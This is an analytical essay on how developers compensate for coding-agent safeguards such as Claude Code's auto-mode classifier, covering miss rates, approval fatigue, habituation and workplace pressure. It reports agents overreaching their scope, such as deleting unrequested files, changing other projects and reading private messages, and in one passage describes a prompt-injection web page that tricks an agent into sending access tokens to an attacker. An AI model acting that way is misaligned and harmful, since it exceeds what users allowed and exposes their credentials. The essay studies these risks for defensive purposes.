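Suppose a safeguard divides the expected loss from each unchecked action by k. If it stops three out of four harmful actions, and the ones it misses are no worse than the ones it stops, k is 4. The developer then lets the agent take more unchecked actions, which multiplies their number by k^c. Total expected loss is the number of unchecked actions multiplied by the expected loss per action, so it changes by a factor of k^c ÷ k, or k^(c − 1).

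The exponent c measures how strongly the developer compensates. The table shows what happens when k is 4.

| c | Unchecked actions | Total expected loss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | One quarter of what it was | No compensation |
| 0.5 | Twice as many | Half of what it was | Partial compensation |
| 1 | Four times as many | Unchanged | Compensation cancels the safeguard, as in homeostasis |
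| 1.5 | Eight times as many | Twice what it was | The developer loses more than before |

The value of c can exceed 1 even when developers are not reckless, because people respond to the protection they think they have, and an enthusiastic developer may overestimate it. Suppose a developer believes a safeguard makes each action 12 times safer when it really makes it 6 times safer. If they let the agent take 12 times as many actions, they will think the total risk is unchanged, but it will have doubled.

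A larger total loss can be worth accepting if the added work is worth more than the added damage. When c is 1, the developer gets k times as many actions for the same expected loss.

The formula also assumes that the extra actions are as dangerous as the old ones. It overestimates the added risk if a developer uses the new safety to run more tests, and underestimates it if the developer starts letting the agent work on a production server, even if the number of actions barely changes.

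### What auto mode catches

Auto mode allows many actions without checking them with a classifier model. The agent can read files, and it can edit those inside the project because developers can review and undo such edits with version control. Narrow always-allow rules still apply, but the program sets aside rules that would let the agent run almost anything, such as a rule allowing any Python command. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow rule allows them.

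The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter decides whether to block each action, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about whether the developer authorised it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. A separate check scans web pages, files and tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

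Anthropic first tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent overreached. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

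In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the developer had consented. For example, a developer might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request without meaning to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

For someone who previously used bypass mode, a miss rate of 17% makes k about 5.9 (1 / 0.17), so the gain disappears if the number of unchecked actions grows by that factor. The miss rate comes from only 52 test actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would put k between about 3 and 11.

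Growth on that scale is possible. Suppose a developer used to run one agent in bypass mode for eight hours a day. After switching to auto mode, they run four at once for the same eight hours and leave one working for seven hours at night. Their daily total rises from 8 agent-hours to 39, or 4.9-fold. If each agent takes as many actions per hour as before, the expected loss falls by only about 17%, although each action is nearly six times safer.

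Auto mode is riskier, however, for a developer who was already checking well. If a hypothetical reviewer who misses only 5% of dangerous actions switched to auto mode, the expected loss would rise 3.4-fold, even if the agent did no more work than before. If the agent then did three times as much, the loss would be about ten times the original. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action.

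Few people may check that well. In a later experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers whose laptops hold a production key.

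| How the developer checked before | Dangerous actions missed before | Missed by auto mode | Growth in actions that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 17% | 5.9-fold |
| Like Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | 11% | 7.8-fold |
| Like a hypothetical careful reviewer | 5% | 17% | None, because the loss is already 3.4 times as high |

A company-wide average can hide the difference between these groups. Suppose a company has 100 developers whose agents take equal numbers of equally risky actions. Twenty-five developers check nothing, and the other 75 miss only 5% of dangerous actions. If everyone moves to auto mode, the average miss rate falls from about 29% to 17%, making the company safer overall. But the 75 careful developers now face 3.4 times their former risk. The company's gain also disappears if its agents do 1.7 times as much work.

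Auto mode's performance also depends on the request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests didn't fully specify what the agent was allowed to touch. For example, one asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, or 54%. At that miss rate, k is only about 1.8. The equivalent checkers in Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from China, approved 93% and 80% of such actions.

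These results partly reflect missing information, because most of the forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and tested the same actions again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%. The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test on the same 24 actions, which shows how much the classifier's answers vary between runs. When the agents redid the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside those limits.

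A developer can therefore weaken the safeguard without increasing the number of unchecked actions. Someone who trusts auto mode may assign larger jobs with vaguer instructions, so the classifier has to infer what they would have allowed. In the formula, k falls while the number of actions rises.

### What developers do with the protection

Salerno and colleagues found that most practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 55.1% said the same of safeguards that limit risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment. Many of these responses may be sensible, because checking prevents less harm when the agent can do less damage.

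These answers do not show how strongly developers respond to safeguards. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who gave agents more autonomy did not report more safeguards. If safeguards strongly encouraged autonomy, the two should tend to occur together. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it could have missed individual developers giving agents more autonomy after adding a safeguard.

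One experiment found weaker protection among people given an extra means of control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of participants approved each action, another relied on automated review, and the third set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

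Participants who set rules for the agent blocked 20 percentage points less of its overreach than those who had to approve each action, and about 15 points less than those with automated review. Most of the rules told the agent to ask for permission, which participants then often gave.

Risk compensation could explain this, if setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. But Yan did not measure how safe participants felt, and the three systems differed in several ways. Yan attributes the result to people liking to keep their options open but then not using them to refuse. The participants were not developers, and the actions involved everyday tasks such as e-mail and purchases.

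Anthropic reports that Claude Code users who used auto mode, at companies that had adopted it, completed about 25% more pull requests. This is a rough measure of how much more work people hand to agents under auto mode. If unchecked actions also grew by 25%, c would be only about 0.13, and the growth would be far below the 5.9-fold growth that cancels the gain over bypass mode. But the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive, and an agent can take many more actions without completing more pull requests.

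*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three companies that use the setting, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This means people are interrupted less, but not necessarily that they hand over more work, since an agent could take the same 90 actions and stop one-ninth as often.

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed describe handing more work to agents. At Nuro, a company developing self-driving technology, Kai Zhou usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Nuro had considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether, so some of this unattended work probably would not have happened without auto mode.

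Zhou and others also go back to manual checks when the stakes are higher. Zhou reviews each comment the agent proposes on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every action by hand on production systems, weighing the time saved against "how catastrophic that would be". These developers adjust the risks they take to the actual danger, but Anthropic chose them for an article promoting auto mode, which would be unlikely to feature developers who use it carelessly.

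Harm would be better evidence than time or output. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates reflect any extra risk people took within a session, so they count against the idea that risk compensation cancels the benefit. But a developer who runs four sessions instead of one could have a lower rate per session and still cause more harm in total. People also chose their own modes, and those doing the most dangerous work may have kept manual approval.

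A better comparison became possible in August 2026, when auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans. A later release extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic could count how many actions each developer's agents took before and after the first change, then compare the growth with that among developers whose default had not yet changed. Excluding people who had already switched to auto mode themselves would remove many of the most enthusiastic users, but the remaining developers would not have chosen the safeguard.

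Besides counting actions, Anthropic would need to record whether developers started using agents on production systems and whether their requests became vaguer, because the danger of the actions could change too. If it had asked developers beforehand how much they enjoyed working with agents, it could see whether the most enthusiastic ones expanded their unchecked work the most.

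## Approval fatigue and trust built by uneventful use

Developers may check an agent less and less even when no safeguard has changed and the tool no longer excites them. One possible cause is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts because they see so many. Another is trust. Most of an agent's actions turn out well, so a developer who has used it for a month has some reason to expect the same of the next action.

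Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for building auto mode and reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It does not say how many users or prompts the figure covers.

### Why careful reviewers also approve most prompts

Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and five of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those five and approve 99.5% of the requests, while someone who reads nothing would approve them all. Users who approve 93% refuse 70 requests, at least 65 of them harmless. They may have wanted a different method or changed their minds about the task. Their 70 refusals could include all five dangerous requests or none of them.

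To measure carelessness, researchers need to know how often people approve dangerous requests. Anthropic's later experiment, in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 93% figure.

The 93% figure also covers only the prompts that people still see. A developer who saves an always-allow rule for running tests no longer adds those easy approvals to the count, and one who works in bypass mode adds hardly any approvals. The acceptance rate could therefore stay the same or fall while agents do more without anyone checking.

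### How repetition wears down attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated, and it happens without any decision to be less careful. In one experiment, researchers showed 15 people 40 computer security warnings four times a day for five days and had them rate the severity of each. A brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their reactions. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each image on the first day and 7.35 by the fifth. Activity in brain areas that process images also fell with repetition, though attention partly recovered overnight.

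People recognise a familiar picture faster, so looking at it less does not prove that they missed anything. The same researchers therefore ran a field experiment to measure what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them on those four.

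The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than many developers see from a coding agent. Even so, the share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks.

The researchers had randomly assigned some of the students to see warnings that kept changing in appearance. In that group, the rejection rate fell only to 76%, compared with 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same. Trust cannot easily explain this gap, because both groups kept installing apps and nothing bad happened to either. Trust could explain some of the decline that remained when the warnings changed, as could boredom with the task.

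After the experiment, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average. They knew which permissions were dangerous and disliked them, but often allowed them. Many developers may do the same, since many of those Wu and colleagues surveyed worried about unsafe commands but still approved actions without close review.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which people who had become used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. If an agent's request to delete a folder has the same format as its requests to run tests, a developer who has approved a hundred test runs may approve the deletion just as quickly.

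### Prompts that people do not understand

People can also ignore permission requests without being tired of them. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users in September 2011, then observed and interviewed another 25 the following month. At the time, Android listed everything an app could access on one screen before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or cancel.

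Only 17% of participants in each study paid attention to permissions during an installation, and 42% of those in the laboratory did not know permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Most respondents said they had decided against an app at least once because of its permissions, but only 20% of laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail.

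Developers are unlikely to miss a prompt that stops their agent, and they understand commands better than most phone users understood Android's permission list. But even an expert may not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A developer has to read the script to judge the request, and may stop doing so after many scripts turn out to be harmless.

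The researchers examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had given too little information, with some reports in both groups. They conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to always allow actions. That is plausible, since a session can bring hundreds of prompts, but the 80 reports would also include any from developers who turned prompts off out of excitement.

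### How practitioners handle permission prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and based a survey on their answers. They put the questions about permissions to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or were unsure whether they had.

Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and someone might well read a request to delete files carefully but skim a request to run a test. In a separate question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Some of them must count less than careful reading as close attention, or overestimate how carefully they read.

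Several other answers help to distinguish possible reasons for loose approval.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 | What it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| They had become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% | Fatigue or trust |
| They oversaw an agent less after it had performed reliably | 31.8% | Trust |
| They sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% | Fatigue or time pressure |
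| They were readier to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor | 57.0% | Trust, which enthusiasm could increase |
| They were readier to grant permission in an isolated environment | 82.2% | Lower exposure |
| They checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% | A judgment of the risk |

The interviews show that it is hard to attribute declining caution to one cause. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were similar and "stopped caring". This could be habituation or a reasonable conclusion that requests like the earlier ones were safe. Another interviewee still read and approved requests manually but found it exhausting. A third, who had three hours to deliver some work, reported shipping generated code without reading any of it after a test passed. The deadline better explains that decision.

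Not everyone became less careful with experience. The interviewee who found approvals exhausting had also become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Developers may trust agents without a complete view of what the agents do. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agents, but 62.6% said they sometimes questioned whether the agents were really doing what the agents claimed. Interviewees seemed less sure of their understanding than survey respondents, perhaps partly because the survey offered only fixed answers.

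Interviewees felt most confident about what they could see, such as the output and the changed files. But an agent that opens a password file while fixing a bug can leave the same visible result as one that never touched it, so a developer who judges reliability by results would count both sessions as successes.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. This matters for always-allow rules because a developer who clicks "don't ask again" at the end of a tiring day will still have the rule in place the next morning.

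### When people approve an agent's overreach

Yan gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which the agent's overreach included reading the user's private messages and buying an airport lounge pass.

| How participants controlled the agent | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Approval rate when prompted about overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
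| Relied on automated review, with prompts for flagged actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, rules and approving each action still differed reliably in blocking, but rules and automated review did not.

People had approved 371 (96%) of the 386 overreaching actions that went ahead. The experiment's design made a high figure inevitable, because no overreaching action in the first two groups could go ahead without a person's approval, so the 96% isn't strong evidence that human approval fails. When blocked actions are counted too, people approved 47% of all overreaching actions in the experiment.

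Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 told the agent to ask and only 16 banned a kind of action outright. Even for private data, where a ban would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose to decide case by case.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for the difference between the groups, because the people who answered the most prompts also blocked the most overreach. Those who approved each action spent an average of 142 seconds on the exercise, or about eight seconds per prompt, so the experiment gives little information about what happens after a month of prompts.

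Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the task, even if a user might welcome it. Among the participants who approved each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it read private messages. Developers may likewise approve an extra test they did not request because they are glad to have it.

### What 300 harmless actions can establish

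Suppose a developer has watched an agent take 300 actions without harm. If each action independently had a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in 300 actions would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer can therefore rule out harm rates above about 1 in 100, but not lower ones.

After n harmless actions, the highest harm rate still compatible with the record is roughly 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for that rate, p.

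| Harmless actions in a row | Time needed at 100 actions a day | Highest harm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 days | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 30 days | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 300 days | About 1 in 10,000 |

The upper limit is higher than the most likely rate. A developer who initially considered every possible rate equally plausible would now estimate a 1 in 302 chance that the next action causes harm. Good test results or other people's experience could justify a lower estimate. It is therefore reasonable to trust an agent more after harmless use, but a few days of such use cannot show that the agent is safe enough for a laptop with a production key.

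A developer might break even by skipping prompts if the daily chance of a $10,000 accident were 1 in 400. Ruling out a higher chance from personal experience alone would take about 1,200 harmless days, or almost five years of work. The agent would have changed many times by then, and its early record might provide little evidence about the current version.

A clean record is also common when the danger is real. If one action in 1,000 causes harm, about 74% of developers will get through their first 300 actions without any. They may conclude that the agent is reliable while the other 26% become more careful, even though the agent is equally risky for both groups.

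The calculation assumes that the danger stays the same from one action to the next. Three hundred successful test runs are very little evidence of how safe the agent's first change to a production database will be. The chance of prompt injection depends on what attackers do, and it can rise suddenly when the agent starts reading web pages. The calculation also assumes that the developer would notice any harm, which is unlikely if the agent has quietly leaked a password.

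Even a perfect record can mislead a developer who is about to stop checking. If the developer refused three dangerous requests during those first weeks, the lack of harm reflects those refusals as well as the agent's behavior, so it doesn't show how the agent would have performed alone.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term normalisation of deviance for the way people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. She developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

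*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened. On earlier flights, engineers had seen erosion in the O-rings, which sealed joints in the shuttle's rocket boosters. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. Launch delays added pressure, until those who wanted to wait had to prove that a flight was unsafe. The people who authorised the launch sincerely believed it was safe, so they were not knowingly taking a bad bet.

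The erosion on the earlier flights was a warning, so those flights were not really uneventful. Developers can also mistake near misses for uneventful sessions. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed other projects too. If a developer easily restores the files and remembers the session as a success, the agent's record will look better than it should.

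To meet a deadline, a developer might use bypass mode on an ordinary laptop once, against Anthropic's advice. They might feel uneasy, then find the next morning that everything is fine. After fifty such nights, running the agent this way may no longer feel like an exception. Enthusiasm could make the first time more tempting, but the habit can grow without it.

Unlike habituation, normalisation changes what people consider acceptable, not just how much they notice. A developer could read every word of a risky request and still approve it because everyone on the team now approves such requests. But where no rule or accepted practice forbids this, calling it deviance assumes that the looser practice is wrong.

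The idea has mainly been applied to organisations that build or deploy AI. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger, who applies the term to companies that let AI systems take consequential actions based on untrusted text. Rehberger argues that these companies drop human oversight because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

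These arguments fit what some developers say about their own habits, but they are not evidence of how common those habits are. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Many teams may correctly judge a rule unnecessary, relax it and suffer no harm.

### Telling fatigue, trust and enthusiasm apart

Researchers have tried to separate fatigue from trust in code review, where people decide whether to accept an agent's finished changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

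Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. The agents' pull requests had not shrunk either. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, because reviewers who trusted the agents more should still have inspected the code as closely as before.

This reasoning is weak because the number of comments doesn't directly measure inspection. Reviewers usually comment after finding something to discuss, so better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read just as carefully. Reviewers can also reasonably inspect less when an agent has earned their trust. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that genuine improvement could explain the rise in approvals.

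Experiments that change one condition at a time could separate the explanations better.

| Change | If fatigue is the cause | If warranted trust is the cause | If enthusiasm is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts start to look different | Developers catch more dangerous commands | Little change | Little change |
| The developer returns from a week's holiday | Checking improves for a while | Little change | Little change |
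| An unfamiliar agent sends the same prompts | Checking stays loose | Checking becomes stricter | Checking depends on how exciting the new agent is |
| The agent moves to a more dangerous task | Checking stays loose | Checking becomes stricter | Checking becomes only slightly stricter, if the developer sees less danger |
| A developer uses an agent for the first time | Checking starts out careful | Checking starts out careful | Checking is loose from the start |

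The app-store experiment included the first of these changes and showed a clear effect of habituation, but its participants were students. For more dangerous tasks, the best evidence is what practitioners say they do. Most of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed reported checking risky requests more carefully, as people should if their trust is warranted. A test with planted commands would show whether they actually do.

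Enthusiasm is easiest to see at first use, before developers have had time to tire of approval prompts and before the agent has built a good record. Anthropic found that even relatively new Claude Code users ran about a fifth of their sessions on full auto-approve. Some of them may have been enthusiasts, but others may have used a sandbox or grown tired of prompts in another tool. The group also included people who had already run dozens of sessions.

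Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve and interrupt the agent more often than less experienced ones. This fits people who trust the agent with routine steps but keep watching its work, since users who were just worn out by supervision would probably interrupt less. But people tired of prompts can still follow the output, and enthusiasts may interrupt often because they enjoy steering the agent.

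Fatigue and enthusiasm may also occur in different people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (a correlation of 0.337). Some of the demands were also associated with approving code without fully understanding it. This suggests that strain leads some developers to approve code loosely even though they are not especially happy with their tools.

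Enthusiasm can still contribute to both fatigue and trust. Someone who loves an agent may use it more, and so answer more approval prompts and see a long run of harmless actions sooner. Researchers will miss this part of enthusiasm's effect if they compare only developers who have seen the same number of prompts, but if they ignore the number of prompts, they may mistake the effect of a job that requires heavy use for the effect of enjoying the agent.

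## How enthusiasm spreads through testimony, workplaces and product design

Other people influence the habits developers form with coding agents. Developers read accounts by people who have turned off every permission prompt, watch colleagues work, and use products whose makers name and promote the setting that turns the prompts off. All of this can make developers excited, but it can also put pressure on them, and a developer who gives in to pressure may feel no excitement.

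### The origins of YOLO mode and vibe coding

The name "YOLO mode" is slightly older than "vibe coding". Cursor (2024) introduced "Yolo Mode" on December 17, in a list of routine improvements to its code editor. It explained in one line that the agent could now run terminal commands automatically, and included no warning. Cursor later extended the mode to MCP tools, which connect an agent to outside services.

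On February 2, 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described "a new kind of coding" on social media. *Word*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, reproduces the post with its timestamp. Karpathy wrote that he would "fully give in to the vibes" and forget that the code existed. He spoke his requests to Cursor's agent, always clicked "Accept All" and no longer read the diffs. When he got an error message, he pasted it in without comment, which usually fixed the problem.

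Karpathy had stopped reading code, whereas Cursor's new setting let developers stop approving commands. A developer can do either without the other, for example by letting an agent run commands without approval and then reading every changed line before using the result.

The looser meaning of "vibe coding" spread quickly. By March 19, major newspapers had covered the term, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) complained that people were applying it to all code written with AI. If careful users of AI also say they are vibe coding, a newcomer may greatly overestimate how many developers have stopped checking the code.

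The name "YOLO mode" spread from Cursor to Claude Code and then to most coding agents by 2026, according to Docker's *YOLO Mode*. Gemini CLI has a `--yolo` flag, and Copilot's command-line version accepts the same flag as an alias for `--allow-all`. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it benefits when developers want to use the mode but worry about its dangers.

Better agents may explain much of this growth in the use of bypass mode. According to *YOLO Mode in Coding Agents*, a developer's blog post, the mode was mostly a hobbyist's trick in 2025, because an agent left alone for an hour tended to produce "confident nonsense". By 2026, an agent left alone for that long often produced useful work.

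### Delight and alarm in one talk

In his own writing, Willison expresses both enthusiasm for unchecked agents and fear of them. In *Designing agentic loops* (2025), he titled a section "The joy of YOLO mode" and called the mode very dangerous but key to getting the most productive results. He listed three ways to use it: in a sandbox, on someone else's computer, or by taking the risk and hoping to catch mistakes in time. "Most people choose option 3," he wrote, but he gave no figures.

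Three weeks later, he spoke at a San Francisco meetup for Claude Code enthusiasts and published the talk as *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025). The audience cheered when he said he would explain why people should always use bypass mode, but nobody cheered when he said he would also explain why they should never use it. The cheer suggests what the audience enjoyed hearing, but it is weak evidence of how they had set up their own laptops.

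Willison said that Claude Code in bypass mode felt like "a completely different product". The default mode at the time required constant attention, while bypass mode let him do something else while the agent worked on a problem. He had finished three projects this way in 48 hours. In one, the agent spent 40 minutes getting a text-recognition model to run on awkward hardware, with three further prompts, while he had breakfast and tinkered with other projects. In another, it got a program from 2001 to run in a web browser. He called all three projects "side quests", pursued out of curiosity.

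The benefit he described is much larger than the few seconds saved by not answering each prompt, because without bypass mode he might not have attempted these projects at all. But he valued them partly out of curiosity, and a developer who did not care about running old software in a browser would have gained less from the same risk.

He then described an attack in which a web page worded as a request for debugging help tricks an agent into collecting access tokens and sending them to an attacker. He warned that anyone who can get text in front of the model should be assumed to control what the agent does next. He rejected AI detection of such attacks because it does not work every time. By that standard, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would not be enough on its own. He considered a sandbox the only credible solution, preferably one that also restricted network access so that stolen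 data could not leave.

Willison's delight seems to have raised the benefits he expected without lowering his perception of the risk. He limited the possible damage by running the text-recognition project in a container, and most of his code was public anyway. But some of the work on the old program took place on his laptop, and he doesn't mention whether he used a sandbox there.

An expert on prompt injection is a poor example of how other enthusiasts judge danger. His praise may also reach more people than his warnings. *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, an online guide, quotes his "different product" remark in a section on when YOLO mode makes sense, and stresses that he understands the risks better than almost anyone. Readers who know little about prompt injection could find this reassuring.

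### Is bypass mode responsible?

In January 2026, a forum user objected that some people concerned with AI safety were letting coding agents run without restrictions. The post, *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, concedes that they will "probably be fine" for now. But the writer worries that models improve every few months while habits stay the same, so people can drift into much greater danger without ever deciding to. Those who accept a small chance of losing all their files should therefore say explicitly that this is the limit of the risk they accept.

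The writer also distrusts the argument that the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits are easy to see and measure, but the risks are invisible until something goes wrong, so a direct comparison tends to favour the benefits. The writer recommends first setting hard limits on the damage an agent can do, then getting as much work as possible out of it within those limits.

Agents can steal information or run malicious code even if they are far from capable of causing a catastrophe. For this reason, the writer also rejects the argument that permissions on one laptop are irrelevant because only a far more capable future AI could be catastrophic.

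The replies were mostly about how to contain an agent. One person ran bypass mode inside an isolated container. Another thought agents were getting so good at finding security flaws that even a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, was unsafe on a computer that mattered. That commenter also said they had seen nobody claim that generous permissions would doom humanity. A third kept permission prompts on but got about 100 an hour and approved them without looking closely.

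In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, starts from the same problem of prompts that nobody reads. He imagines two colleagues, Bob, who approves each action, and Alice, who uses bypass mode. Fisher thinks Bob is more likely to cause an accident in production, because Bob's reluctance to turn off prompts suggests that his machine holds credentials he wouldn't trust the agent with. Fisher expects that Bob will sooner or later approve something he shouldn't.

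Fisher proposes treating an agent like an employee instead. Companies give each employee an account that can reach only certain files and services, rather than reading every script the employee runs. Those limits work equally well all day, while a reviewer gets tired. An agent with its own restricted credentials could then run any script without review.

However, Alice and Bob differ in two ways: Alice has no prompts and limited credentials, while Bob has prompts and powerful credentials. If Bob had Alice's credentials, he would be at least as safe as she is, though slower. Fisher believes bypass mode forces people to set up proper limits, but Claude Code does not check for them before starting in that mode. If Willison was right that most people take the risk, many developers who use bypass mode have Bob's credentials and no prompts.

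In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a developer describes how they stopped writing code after a new Claude model came out in September 2025 and stopped reviewing code after another in November. After a third release, they turned off permission prompts, but first they created a separate user account for the agent, with its own credentials, most of them read-only. At each stage they had asked themselves, "Why am I the limiting factor here?"

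The developer says the account is far from perfectly isolated, but isolated enough to stop "a bumbling intern" from destroying anything important. They now keep six sessions open per project and merge five to ten pull requests a day without reading the code. They rely instead on tests, reviews by other copies of Claude and daily log checks. Their reasons include speed and growing trust in the models, as well as any excitement.

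Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that an agent running without permission prompts needs some limit on what it can access, but they disagree about whether the prompts add useful protection. Nobody offers figures on how many people using bypass mode have set any limits.

### Following colleagues

Developers are more likely to try an agent when people around them already use it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tracked which Microsoft engineers first opened Copilot's command-line agent each week in early 2026. They compared engineers whose coworkers had used it in the previous two weeks with those whose coworkers had not. When more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher. With that increase, a 5% chance of trying it in a given week would become about 14%. When an engineer's direct manager had used it, the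 odds were 82% higher.

These associations were weaker for continued use. An engineer whose manager used the agent had only 22% higher odds of still using it regularly in the first two weeks. Seeing colleagues use a tool may do more to get someone to try it than to make them like it.

The researchers could not tell whether engineers influenced each other or were already similar, because engineers who are curious about new tools may work in the same teams. Engineers might also take a manager's use of the agent as an instruction. The study counted any use of the agent, so it does not show whether people copied their colleagues' permission settings. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend making the use of these tools visible to peers, and acknowledge that Microsoft encourages the use of AI tools.

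### Targets and fear of falling behind

Some employers now measure how much their developers use AI. Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use it every week. In May 2026, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* reported that some staff were automating unnecessary tasks to increase their count of tokens, the units of text a model processes. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reported that others ran autonomous agents on pointless jobs to climb an internal ranking. Amazon scrapped the ranking, and a senior executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

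An agent given a pointless task can still delete files or follow an attacker's instructions, and its work has no value to justify that risk. The employee who started it may not like agents at all, but would look much like an enthusiast in a usage log.

Amazon still uses such measures. In an October memo to its engineers, the company called the measures "deeply flawed" but said that people and teams not adopting AI were falling behind. It also told engineers that if AI did not help their work, they should explain why to their managers, and that doing so showed good judgment. Amazon did not state in the memo whether the figures affect promotions, so engineers have to guess how much a low number could hurt them.

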